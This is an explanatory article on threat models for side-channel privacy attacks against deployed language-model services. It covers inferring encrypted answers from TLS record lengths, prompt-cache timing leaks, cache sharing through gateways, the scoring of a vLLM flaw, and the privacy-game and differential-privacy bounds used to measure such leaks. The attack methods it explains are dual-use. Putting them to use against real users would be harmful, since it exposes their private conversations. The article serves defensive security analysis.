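# Network-adjacent adversaries and threat models for privacy attacks on deployed machine-learning services

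## Machine-learning services and what encryption leaves visible

A machine-learning service runs a trained model on its operator's computers and lets customers use it over a network. Chat assistants built on large language models are the best-known kind. Others include translation tools, image classifiers and agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task). People enter private information into these services, such as medical symptoms and unfinished contracts. Encryption protects nearly all of this traffic, so a stranger who intercepts it cannot read it.

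A stranger can still measure encrypted traffic. Every message has a size, every answer takes some time to arrive, and a large service runs many customers' requests on the same hardware. A side channel is information that leaks through a by-product of a computation, such as its duration or the size of its messages. How much a side channel matters depends on who can measure it. A threat model states who the adversary is, what it can observe and do, what it wants, and what counts as its success. Many threat models in this field describe the adversary as "network-adjacent". Strictly, such an adversary shares a network segment with the target, as two guests on the same hotel Wi-Fi do, but papers also use the term loosely for other nearby positions.

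### The route of a request

When someone in a café types a question into a chat assistant on a laptop, the laptop first looks up the assistant's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connects to the server at that address and agrees on encryption keys with it. Encrypted packets then travel over the café's wireless network to its router, on to the café's internet provider, and perhaps across several other networks to a data centre. Anyone who runs equipment along this path, or who can listen to the café's wireless signal, may be able to record the packets. A path observer is an adversary that sees the encrypted packets but cannot decrypt them.

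Some requests pass through an intermediary on their way to the model provider. A company may send all its employees' questions through a gateway that keeps logs and controls spending, or it may buy access from a reseller. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes one such product, a proxy between the user and whichever model provider the customer has chosen. Encryption normally runs from the user to the gateway and then separately from the gateway to the provider, so the gateway's operator has access to the readable text in between. *STREAM* (2026), a design for sending model output from computing clusters to users through a relay, addresses this problem by encrypting the text a second time with a key that never passes through the relay. A gateway that has to read requests to log or filter them cannot use this method, so its customers have to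 trust its operator about as much as they trust the provider.

A gateway also changes what a path observer can see. The café's internet provider sees a connection to the gateway and may not learn which model company receives the requests. Someone watching the link between the gateway and the model company sees many customers' requests, all coming from the gateway's address.

The service's front end decrypts the request, checks the account and passes the prompt to a scheduler, which assigns it to a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. GPUs are expensive, and most would sit idle most of the time if each customer had a separate one, so customers share them. This sharing exposes customers to adversaries who need no access to the café's network. A fellow tenant is an adversary with an ordinary account on a service whose machines or caches also serve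 the victim. A co-located adversary runs its own program on the same physical machine as the victim's computation.

### Tokens, batches, caches and streaming

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tokenize", which may split into "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the word that follows it, and a full stop is usually a token of its own. The major vendors make their splitting rules public because customers need them to use the service, so an outsider can work out how any given text divides.

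Once the prompt reaches a GPU, the model handles it in two stages, which *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) calls prefill and decode. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time, in order, because each new token depends on the prompt and on every token before it. Formally, the model draws the token r<sub>i</sub> from the distribution p(r<sub>i</sub> | P, r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>i−1</sub>), where P is the prompt.

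Three engineering choices make this fast enough to sell, and all of them come up repeatedly in the attacks on these services.

The first is batching. A GPU does many calculations in parallel, so the server groups requests from different users and advances them together. A user's waiting time then depends partly on how many other people are asking questions at that moment. (The literature also uses "token batching" for something quite different, namely putting several tokens of one answer into a single network message.)

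The prompt cache avoids repeated work. For every token, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the server stores in a "KV cache" and reuses for each new word of the answer. Many operators keep these results after the request has ended. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the server loads the stored results for the shared beginning and computes only the rest. The match has to start at the first token, so a difference early in the prompt forces the server to recompute everything after it. The cache can still save a lot of computation, since a chat program typically resends the whole conversation with each new question, and a company's assistant may put the same long instructions in front of every customer's request. Pennas and colleagues list OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi among the services that reuse prompts this way. They also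 cite earlier measurements in which up to 30% of requests shared a beginning with a request from a different user.

A long answer can take many seconds to generate, so the service streams it, sending each piece as the model produces it so that the user can read along. The delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece is called the time to first token. The prompt usually travels to the server as one message, so its packets reveal much less about its wording than the answer's packets reveal about the answer's wording.

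### Why speed-ups create side channels

A server that skips work for some inputs finishes those inputs sooner, and anyone who can time the server learns something about the input. The prompt cache shows this clearly. As a simplification, suppose that a prompt has n tokens, that the cache already holds the first c of them, that the GPU needs t seconds of prefill per token, and that the request waits q seconds for its turn. Then

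time to first token ≈ q + (n − c) · t

With nothing in the cache, the same prompt takes about q + n · t seconds, so the cache saves c · t seconds. If 2,000 tokens are cached and each token takes 0.1 milliseconds, the cache saves 0.2 seconds, which an ordinary computer can easily measure.

The formula also fits the timings Pennas and colleagues took of models of different sizes on two generations of GPU. The gap between cached and uncached prompts widened with longer shared beginnings (a larger c) and larger models (a larger t), and narrowed on the faster GPU. Under heavy load it nearly vanished, because q grew long and irregular and masked the saving. The same service could therefore leak when it is quiet but not when it is busy, and a measurement on a quiet test server may not hold for a busy one.

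Speculative decoding, like caching, can make response time depend on the text. A small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work by Carlini and Nasr, who used these variations in speed to infer properties of encrypted conversations. Even without such shortcuts, a longer answer takes longer to write, and its length may depend on what the user asked for.

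Cryptographic programmers usually prevent timing leaks by writing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is. Applied strictly to a language model, this would make every answer as slow as the slowest one, which few operators would accept. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) treats side channels more generally as by-products of designs that put efficiency first, not of flaws in the encryption. "Inevitable" is a strong word, because operators can remove a good deal of the signal if they accept higher bandwidth use and longer delays.

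### What TLS hides and what it reveals

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. It lets the user's device check that it is talking to the right server, keeps outsiders from reading the data, and exposes any attempt to alter the data on the way. But Rescorla writes in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits".

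The reason lies in how TLS packs data. It cuts the stream into records, and each record consists of a short unencrypted header followed by an encrypted body. The header gives the length of the body, which is the sum of four numbers:

record length = content + padding + 1 + cipher overhead

The single byte marks the type of content, and the overhead is constant for the ciphers in common use. Padding is filler that the sender may add before encrypting, and an observer cannot tell from a record's length how much of it is padding. The standard lets the application decide how much to add. If it adds none, the length of each record increases byte for byte with the length of its content. Some services send their answers over QUIC, a newer transport protocol that takes its keys from TLS but packs data differently. An observer then works from packet sizes, which increase with content length in a similar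 way.

An observer can also see when each packet passes and whether it is going to or from the user. The observer often learns the service's name as well, because the opening message of a TLS connection normally carries it unencrypted. Encrypted Client Hello, an extension standardized in March 2026, hides the name. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues caution in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* that this is not enough by itself, since unencrypted DNS lookups and the server's address can still reveal the destination. The extension therefore does little to hide an assistant that runs on its own addresses.

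Record lengths can give away information about an encrypted answer. Suppose an answer begins "I need more details about your rash," and the service sends one token per record, without padding, wrapped in 40 bytes of fixed formatting. With one byte for the type and 16 for the cipher, every record is 57 bytes longer than its token.

| Token (with its leading space) | Characters | Record length in bytes |
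|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 58 |
| need | 5 | 62 |
| more | 5 | 62 |
| details | 8 | 65 |
| about | 6 | 63 |
| your | 5 | 62 |
| rash | 5 | 62 |
| . | 1 | 58 |

A path observer sees only the right-hand column. Subtracting 57 from each number gives 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. Real traffic has shown the same pattern. When Cloudflare inspected a stream from its own service in 2024, the packets for "Port" and "ug" had lengths of 95 and 93, each 91 plus the number of letters.

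Lengths alone do not determine the words. "I need some details about your rash" and "I need more details about your rash" produce the same sequence, because "some" and "more" both have four letters. Weiss and colleagues note that "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, has close to 800,000 grammatical completions. Their attack therefore used a language model to pick the most likely sentence, and relied on assistants' tendency to repeat their own phrases. The example also works only if traffic is unpadded, and Weiss and colleagues found that the vendors they examined were not padding theirs at the time. Cloudflare responded by adding filler of random length to every message, so subtraction no longer reveals the lengths, but arrival times are still visible.

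### What an adversary may want

Researchers have looked for quite different things in these signals, and a result about one of them says little about the others. The main targets are these:

- The text or the topic of a prompt or an answer. A topic is far easier to recover than a text, and it can do as much harm where the subject itself is dangerous to discuss. McDonald and Bar Or, for instance, set out only to recognise whether a conversation concerned one chosen subject.
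- An attribute of the user's input, such as the language into which the user wants a document translated. The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the total response time can be enough to tell them apart.
- Whether somebody used a particular document or prompt recently. This is what a shared prompt cache tends to give away, and a competitor might care a great deal that a law firm's assistant has just read a certain merger agreement.
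- Whether a particular record was in the model's training data. The person at risk here may never have used the service. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, then to learn that a record was in the training set is to learn the diagnosis.
- Which model, or which agent, is in use.

Some observers want the last target for its own sake, even though it seems harmless and the name of the service often reveals most of it. An employer, for example, may want to find AI agents that staff have installed without permission, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers using network traffic to do so. This method requires a capture point on the path and trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probable answer that does not identify the user or the program.

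More often, identifying the model is a step towards the other targets. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, how fast they write and which phrases they favour, so an adversary that has prepared for one model may do badly against another. Weiss and colleagues improved their reconstructions by training on sample answers from the assistant under attack, and McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate classifier for each model they tested. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers both identifying the model and classifying the prompt. From packet sizes, times and directions alone, a classifier picked the right model out of ten with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the success rate averaged over the models. The ten models ran on the researchers' own server and the classifier had trained on all of them, so the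 figure is best read as what is possible under good conditions. Recognising which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent was harder, at 76.7%. That test held the model fixed, so the result applies to an observer who already knows which model is answering.

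## Step one: fix where the adversary stands

Only some adversaries can observe each of the signals described so far. A café's internet provider can record the sizes of a customer's packets, but another user of the same chat assistant cannot. Timing the assistant's prompt cache requires an account, which that user already has but the provider would need to open. A threat model should therefore begin with the adversary's position. Four questions are usually enough to describe it: what the adversary can see, whether it can send its own requests to the service, whether it can repeat a measurement, and what it takes to obtain the position.

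Repetition matters because most of these signals are noisy. An adversary that can time the same request a hundred times can average out the effect of a busy network, but one that watches a stranger's connection gets only one measurement each time the stranger asks a question.

| Position | What it sees | Own requests? | Repeat a measurement? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same local network as the user | Sizes and times of the user's packets, often the service's name | Yes, through its own account, but these reveal nothing directly about the user | Only when the user sends something again | Being within radio range, plus the Wi-Fi password for a fuller view |
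| Internet provider or state on the path | The same for very many users, and often who each user is | As above | As above, but it can collect for months | Nothing extra for the provider; for others, a tap, a legal order or a helpful insider |
| Fellow tenant of the service or of a gateway | Its own answers and how long they took, never the victim's packets | Yes, and the attack consists of them | Yes, up to the rate limit, though its own requests may change the cache | An account and usage fees |
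| Tenant of the same data centre or machine | In the same data centre, steadier response times; on the same machine, traces that the victim's computation leaves in shared hardware | Yes, if it also has an account | For as long as it stays there | A rented machine, plus the difficulty of landing on the right one |
| Program on the user's own device | Anything from traffic totals to the readable text, depending on its permissions | Often, sometimes in the user's name | Yes | Persuading the user to install it, or owning the device |

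One adversary can hold two of these positions. McDonald and Bar Or call their adversary passive because it only listens to the victim's traffic. But its classifier needs training examples, which the researchers produced by sending up to 21,716 queries to each model. A real eavesdropper would first need to become a paying customer to collect such examples.

Customers whose caches a provider normally keeps separate can end up sharing one when they go through a gateway. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers. The adversary has an ordinary OpenRouter account with some credit, times the replies on its own computer, and has no access to the gateway's systems or the victim's network. The providers separate the caches of different customer organisations, but OpenRouter signs in to each provider with its own credentials, so all its users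 appear to each provider as one organisation. At all three providers Fahey tested, accounts that shared no cached prompts when they contacted the provider directly did share them through OpenRouter, although at OpenAI this happened in only 4.8% of requests. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys. A company may therefore be exposed to strangers on the same gateway even if its provider truthfully says that it isolates customers from one another.

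### What Wi-Fi encryption, VPNs and content delivery networks change

Most wireless networks add their own encryption in addition to TLS. Someone without the password can still record the size and time of each transmission, and the device's hardware address, from the radio signal. The encryption hides internet addresses, so this listener does not directly learn which service the device is talking to. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) notes that the hardware address alone can be enough to follow a device from place to place.

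A person who knows the password may see far more. On networks that use the older WPA2 standard with one shared password, another guest can often decrypt the wireless layer and see the TLS packets much as the router does. The newer WPA3 standard prevents this, but whoever runs the router sees those packets under either standard.

An attack's published accuracy may not hold for an adversary who observes the traffic from a different place. McDonald and Bar Or name an internet provider, a government agency and a fellow customer on coffee-shop Wi-Fi as possible adversaries. They recorded their traffic on the machines that sent the queries, where the length of every TLS record is readable. An internet provider can read the same lengths from the packets it carries. A listener outside the wireless encryption sees only radio frames, each of which may contain several records or part of one. The accuracy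 figures are therefore more likely to hold for the internet provider and the agency than for the coffee-shop customer.

A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a VPN server. As Barnes and colleagues explain for one common tunnelling protocol, the only addresses an outsider sees are those at the two ends of the tunnel. The café and its internet provider no longer see a connection to the assistant, but they still see packet sizes and times, mixed with those of whatever else the device is sending. Some VPN protocols, such as WireGuard, also round the data in each packet up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which makes the length of a single word harder to infer. The VPN company takes the internet provider's former position, since it sees the connection to the assistant and usually knows who its customer is. A VPN doesn't protect against a fellow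 tenant, who doesn't need the user's packets.

A content delivery network (CDN) runs servers in many cities that answer nearby users and pass their requests on to the service's own data centre. The user's encrypted connection normally ends at the CDN's server, so the CDN's operator, like a gateway's operator, can read the traffic. An observer near the user sees an IP address that thousands of websites may share, so Encrypted Client Hello can hide which one the user is visiting. The CDN may also regroup the pieces of a streamed answer, which changes the packet sizes an observer records.

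The path also includes the links behind the CDN. Documents leaked in 2013 described MUSCULAR, an American surveillance programme that tapped the cables between data centres of companies such as Google and Yahoo. Barnes and colleagues note that traffic on those cables was unencrypted at the time.

### Vocabularies from network security

Cryptographers often test protocols against the Dolev-Yao attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in 1983. This attacker carries every message and can read, block, alter, replay or invent messages, but it cannot decrypt anything without the key. A 2022 terminology draft circulated at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, suggests calling it a "malicious messenger", as distinct from an "oppressive observer", who only uses what it learns.

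The Dolev-Yao attacker is both too strong and too weak for studying side channels. It can rewrite the whole conversation, which a guest on hotel Wi-Fi usually cannot do. But the model treats encryption as perfect and ignores the size and timing of messages, so a protocol can be provably secure against this attacker even if every packet reveals the length of a word.

Internet engineers publish standards and guidance as numbered documents called RFCs. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) assumes that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel" and that the computers at both ends have not been compromised. It then classifies weaker attackers by ability and location. A passive attacker only reads packets, while an active one also sends them. An on-path attacker sits along the route and can read, change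 or remove what passes. An off-path attacker can send packets, even with a forged return address, but does not normally receive packets meant for others. Sharing a local link with the target is a special case of being on the path.

The terms suit a path observer well, since it is on-path and passive, but they describe a fellow tenant badly. A fellow tenant is off the victim's path, but it forges nothing and doesn't need to get onto the path, because it learns what it wants from answers to its own requests. Rescorla and Korver's closest category is inappropriate usage, where an authorised user does something the rules forbid, yet each request a fellow tenant sends may be permissible. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in proposed additions to RFC 3552, warned more generally that a threat model that covers only communications may no longer match reality.

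RFC 7624, by Barnes and colleagues, grew out of the 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance and describes an idealised attacker with much wider access. This attacker can see every packet at any point on any route, read data stored on machines in between, and pool its findings with other attackers, but does nothing that would reveal it. The RFC distinguishes observation, which is reading information directly, from inference, which is working it out from what is visible. Encryption usually prevents observation but protects less well against inference. One example of inference is identifying the web page someone visited by comparing the amount of data sent with the known sizes of the site's files. An attack on streamed answers works in much the same way.

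The pervasive observer is the right model for a state or a large network operator, but not for a nosy neighbour. Much of its power comes from linking sessions. For example, it can identify a user by matching an encrypted session with an unencrypted one from the same device. An observer at a single café sees far less. Experiments that test one connection at a time reveal little about what a pervasive observer could learn by combining many.

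These documents all concern networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on artificial intelligence, but it has no entry for these positions either. For systems that generate text or images, it lists four things an attacker may control or use: training data, queries to the model, outside resources such as web pages that the model will read, and the model itself. For predictive systems it lists six, including the training labels and the source code. Query access comes closest to describing the fellow tenant. NIST says this access can vary in how much control the attacker has over generation and how rich the output is, but does not mention response time. Its white-box, grey-box and black-box categories describe what the attacker knows about the model, not where the attacker is.

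NIST mentions side channels as one way to steal a model, citing work that used electromagnetic signals. It says it leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable, but an assessor who uses only the NIST categories won't be prompted to ask who can see the traffic.

### What "adjacent" means in a vulnerability score

The traditional taxonomy that most security teams meet is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams. Part of the score is the attack vector, which measures how far away an attacker can be and still exploit the flaw. Three of the four possible values are "Physical", "Local" and "Network". "Physical" means the attacker must touch the device. "Local" means the attacker works through the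 ability to read, write or run things on the device, or tricks a user into doing so. "Network" covers attacks from across one or more routers, up to the whole internet.

The remaining value, "adjacent", applies when the attack is "limited at the protocol level to a logically adjacent topology", such as a shared wireless link (Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, for example), a local subnet, or a restricted administrative domain like a secure VPN. Version 3.1 and version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (the latter published in 2023) both define it this way.

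The definition of "adjacent" has changed between versions of CVSS. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* collects the successive wordings. Version 2 required access to the same broadcast or collision domain, roughly the same stretch of local network. Version 3.0 excluded any attack that could cross a router. In the user guide for version 3.1, FIRST explained that it had widened the definition to settle doubts about VPNs and similar limited-access networks. An "adjacent" flaw from 2016 may therefore require the attacker to be in a different place than one from 2026 does.

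CVSS measures the attacker's distance to the vulnerable system, but privacy papers that use "network-adjacent" often mean distance to the victim. An attacker on the same hotel Wi-Fi as the victim is close to the victim but may be a continent away from the server whose unpadded responses cause the leak.

CVSS version 4.0 accounts for on-path attackers in metrics other than the attack vector. A flaw that requires an on-path attacker counts as having "attack requirements", and a victim's application sending traffic over an untrusted network counts as "passive" user interaction. These metrics don't distinguish an eavesdropper in a café from a national internet provider, although the provider can observe far more people. FIRST scores remote attacks higher because more people could carry them out. The score doesn't include the number of customers affected, so a threat model has to record that separately.

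### Scoring the leak in vLLM's prompt cache

vLLM is open-source software for running language models on servers. In May 2025 the public catalogue of software flaws gained an entry, CVE-2025-46570, about its prompt cache. According to MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the time saved on a matching prompt is large enough for an attacker to recognise and exploit. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. The entry has a score of 2.6, "low", and a string of codes, called the vector, from which the score follows. Its first half, AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:R, describes how hard the attack is to carry out, and four more codes cover its scope and impact.

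The entry contains the letters without the reasoning behind them. The right-hand column below is the most natural reading of FIRST's definitions.

| Code | Meaning in version 3.1 | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network | The attacker sends prompts to the server over a network |
| AC:H | Attack complexity: high, because success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | The victim's text must still be in the cache, and the server must be quiet enough for the time saving to show |
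| PR:L | Privileges required: low | The attacker needs an ordinary account that can send prompts |
| UI:R | User interaction: required | Somebody else must have sent the text the attacker is looking for |
| S:U | Scope: unchanged | The leaked information belongs to the same vLLM server |
| C:L | Confidentiality impact: low | The attacker gets limited information, such as whether a guess was right |
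| I:N, A:N | No impact on integrity or availability | Timing a response alters nothing and stops nothing |

CVSS turns each letter into a fixed weight. For this vector, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 1.18

The sum is 2.59, and CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 2.6. The 0.85 is the weight for "network".

The attack vector is "network" rather than "adjacent", even though attacker and victim share a back end, because it describes how the attacker reaches the vulnerable software. Here the attacker reaches it as every customer does, by sending a request from anywhere. The sharing happens afterwards, in the server's memory, and doesn't limit where the attacker's computer can be. Under FIRST's guidance for version 3.1, scorers should choose "network" even if the attacker has to be on the same company intranet.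 Version 4.0 keeps the rule that an attack possible over a wide area network is "network" but drops the sentence about intranets, so the right choice for a server that only staff can reach through a VPN is now more open to argument.

Labelling the flaw "adjacent" instead of "network" would lower its CVSS attack-vector weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and its score from 2.6 to 2.3, which is still "low". The label has more effect on how people respond to the flaw. An operator who reads "adjacent" may move the server to a separate network segment and consider the matter closed, although the operator's own customers are the people who can exploit the flaw.

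Version 4.0 would describe the same leak differently. Its attack complexity metric covers only the effort of getting round security measures, so the need for a quiet server and a surviving cache entry would probably move to attack requirements. FIRST also says that accounts people can create for themselves generally do not count as a privilege. The attacker would then need no privileges on a public service, but an account on a company's internal server would still count. User interaction is less clear, and two careful scorers could disagree about it, because in version 4.0 it involves the victim's contact with the attacker's "payload" and a cache-timing attack has no payload.

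Whichever version a scorer uses, FIRST tells them to assume the software is in the vulnerable configuration. The 2.6 therefore applies to a vLLM server that has its prompt cache on and serves people who should not learn about one another. Whether "low" is the right rating depends on what users type into the server.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to write only "network-adjacent", which could mean on the same Wi-Fi as the user, on the same subnet as the model server, or merely with the same cloud provider. Even OpenSSF's glossary entry *Adjacent Attacker* (2024) is inconsistent. It defines the term as being on the same physical or logical network as the vulnerable component, then summarises the CVSS value as a shared physical network only. A usable description names both ends and the link between them, so that a reader can check each part against a real service. For example: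 "The adversary has a paid account on the same gateway as the victim. It times replies on its own computer, can send as many requests as the rate limit allows, and cannot see the victim's packets."

Another mistake is to assume that a remote attacker can measure the times recorded in the server's log. The log is convenient in a laboratory because it records exactly when the model began and finished its work. A remote customer can measure only the total delay, which also includes the queue, the front end and the network in both directions. Suppose the log shows that cached prompts start 5 milliseconds sooner, while the customer's timings of identical requests vary by 40 milliseconds. A single remote measurement then reveals almost nothing about whether a prompt was cached. The experiment has demonstrated a leak only to someone who can read the server's log, normally the operator.

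Fahey avoided this by timing replies from a virtual machine in a commercial data centre, which any customer could rent. From there, timing alone revealed cache sharing between OpenRouter accounts at one of the three providers, Fireworks. At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence was a field in the reply that gives the number of tokens read from the cache. Any customer can read that field, so the adversary's stated position still holds, but removing the timing signal would not fix those two cases.

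A threat model can also easily give the adversary a position that already grants more than the attack yields. An employer with administrator rights on a laptop can read the screen, so it learns nothing more by guessing the topic of a conversation from packet sizes. The same is true of the operator of a gateway that decrypts every request. Threat models could borrow a rule from CVSS, which counts only the increase in access as impact. In FIRST's example, an attacker who could already read some files gains the ability to change them, and the score reflects only that new ability.

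Traffic analysis can still be useful to a government that can order a provider to hand over conversations. Barnes and colleagues observe that such an order requires somebody's cooperation, which may come to light, and that a foreign provider is much harder to compel. Passive listening works against foreign providers and cannot be detected from either end of the connection.

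## Step two: state the privacy goal as a game

Besides the adversary's position, a threat model must define success precisely enough to test. Many use a phrase such as "the attacker learns the user's prompt", which is too vague. Someone watching a medical assistant's traffic who guesses that a prompt is in English and mentions pain has learned something about it, but could have guessed as much without watching. If they recover everything except the patient's name, one assessor may call the attack a failure and another a disaster. The phrase also doesn't specify how often the adversary must succeed, against whom, or after how many attempts.

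Cryptographers avoid this vagueness by defining security as a game. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) survey the games that machine-learning researchers have borrowed from cryptography. A privacy game is a probabilistic experiment with two parties, a challenger and an adversary. The challenger runs the system, holds a secret, and shows the adversary only what an adversary in its position could see. The adversary then guesses the secret. Because the rules fix every step, two people who each run the same game many times should measure about the same success rate.

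### Two worlds and a guess

Take a fellow tenant who wants to know whether a law firm's assistant has recently read a certain merger agreement. A game for this goal could run as follows:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the firm's assistant sends a prompt that contains the agreement. On tails, it sends an equally long prompt that contains unrelated text.
2. The other customers behave the same way in both cases.
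3. The adversary, who already has a copy of the agreement, sends up to 20 requests from its own account and times the replies. It never sees the firm's packets.
4. The adversary answers "yes" if it believes the coin came up heads and "no" otherwise.

The game's two worlds, heads and tails, must differ only in the secret. If the unrelated text were shorter, the adversary might win by noticing that the server was less busy, and its success would not be evidence about the cache. Step 3 specifies everything the adversary observes (its view) and how much it may do (its budget).

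The usual score is the advantage:

advantage = Pr["yes" when the secret is present] − Pr["yes" when it is absent]

An adversary that always answers "yes" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that answers at random. A perfect adversary scores 1. With a fair coin, the advantage also equals twice the chance of a correct answer, minus one, so an adversary that is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

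For secrets with more than two values, Salem and colleagues compare the success rate with a baseline, the rate an adversary would reach from prior knowledge alone:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Pouryousef and colleagues tested six equally common kinds of prompt, so the baseline is 1/6 and their classifier's 76.7% accuracy is an advantage of about 0.72. The correction is much larger when the baseline is high. If 94% of a service's users write in English, an attack that correctly identifies a user's language 95% of the time has an advantage of only 0.17.

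### Total variation, the limit on every adversary

An experiment measures the advantage of only the adversary it tests, and a stronger one might do better. In *NetShaper*, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) streamed 100 videos 100 times each over an encrypted connection and trained two classifiers to recognise the video from the traffic. An established classifier had an accuracy of 0.01, no better than random guessing. A newer one scored above 0.99 on the same traffic. Anyone who had tried only the established classifier could have concluded that the traffic was safe.

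Total variation distance removes the dependence on a particular classifier. It is the largest advantage that any adversary with the given view could have, however much computing power it uses. Suppose reply times fall into three groups, with these invented frequencies:

| Reply | Text cached | Text not cached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
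| Slow | 10% | 60% | −50 points |

An adversary that answers "yes" only to fast replies has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. One that also answers "yes" to medium replies gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. No rule does better, because the second adversary says "yes" to every reply speed that is more common when the text is cached. The total variation distance is therefore 0.5, which is also half the sum of the absolute differences.

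A real view may contain thousands of packet sizes and times, with too many combinations to tabulate. Researchers therefore look for lower and upper bounds on total variation. A successful attack shows that total variation is at least as large as the attack's advantage, but only a mathematical proof can show that it is no larger than some limit.

### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined the game that most later work on training data has built on. The challenger draws a training set of n records from a population and trains a model on it. It then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or from the whole population. The adversary receives the record, the model, the number n and a description of the population, and guesses where the record came from.

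The game draws the non-member from the whole population, including the training set. Some later games draw it only from outside the training set, which can give an adversary an advantage even when the model leaks nothing. Salem and colleagues show this with a population in which one record makes up half of all draws. That record is almost certain to be in the training set, so it can almost never appear as a non-member. An adversary that ignores the model and answers "member" whenever it sees this record gets an advantage of nearly 0.5.

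The adversary in these games may hold the model itself or may only send it queries, sometimes up to a fixed number. None of the kinds of access that Salem and colleagues describe includes how long an answer took or the size of the packets that carried it. Timing is easy to add, since the challenger can return the delay along with the answer. But their survey covers only training data, not the prompts that customers send later, which a server may reveal even if its model passes a membership test.

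Salem and colleagues also warn that games are sequential programs and do not easily describe many parties acting at once, as when several organisations train a model together. The same difficulty arises on a shared server, where the victim's and the adversary's requests overlap and the outcome depends on the order in which the server processes them.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. A training procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if changing one record in the training set never changes the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Many practical systems use a looser version that allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ.

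This limits the advantage in the membership game. Write p for the chance that the adversary says "yes" about a member and f for the chance that it says "yes" about a non-member. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, p can be at most e times f. The same rule applies to "no" answers, so 1 − f can be at most e times 1 − p. The gap between p and f is widest when both limits hold exactly, which happens at f = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 and p = e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. The advantage is then

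(e − 1)/(e + 1) ≈ 0.46

Yeom and colleagues first proved a limit of e<sup>ε</sup> − 1, which is uninformative at ε = 1 because it exceeds 1. *That which we call private* (2019) lowered the limit to 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup>, and *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) then lowered it to the formula above. The table compares the three limits with δ = 0.

| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 | 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup> | (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1) |
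|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At ε = 1, even the best formula allows for an adversary who could be right 73% of the time when a fair coin decides membership. At ε = 10, it gives practically no guarantee. The 2020 paper adds that the standard membership experiment draws training records independently. Real training sets often contain related records, such as several patients from one family or hospital, which the experiment does not represent.

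The guarantee also covers only the data that the definition allows to change. If a hospital trains a model with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the patient records in the training set, but not the symptoms a doctor later types into the finished model.

### A definition for the path observer

Pouryousef and colleagues represent a path observer's view as a list of packet times, sizes and directions. Their observer cannot see IP addresses, although a real one usually can. It also knows exactly where each conversation starts and ends, which a real one has to work out.

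In a game based on this view, the challenger could flip a coin to choose which of two prompts to send to the assistant, then give the adversary the resulting list. A workable definition has to specify which pairs of prompts should look alike. If any pair were allowed, one prompt could lead to a one-word answer and the other to ten pages, and the service could hide the difference only by making every answer as long as the longest.

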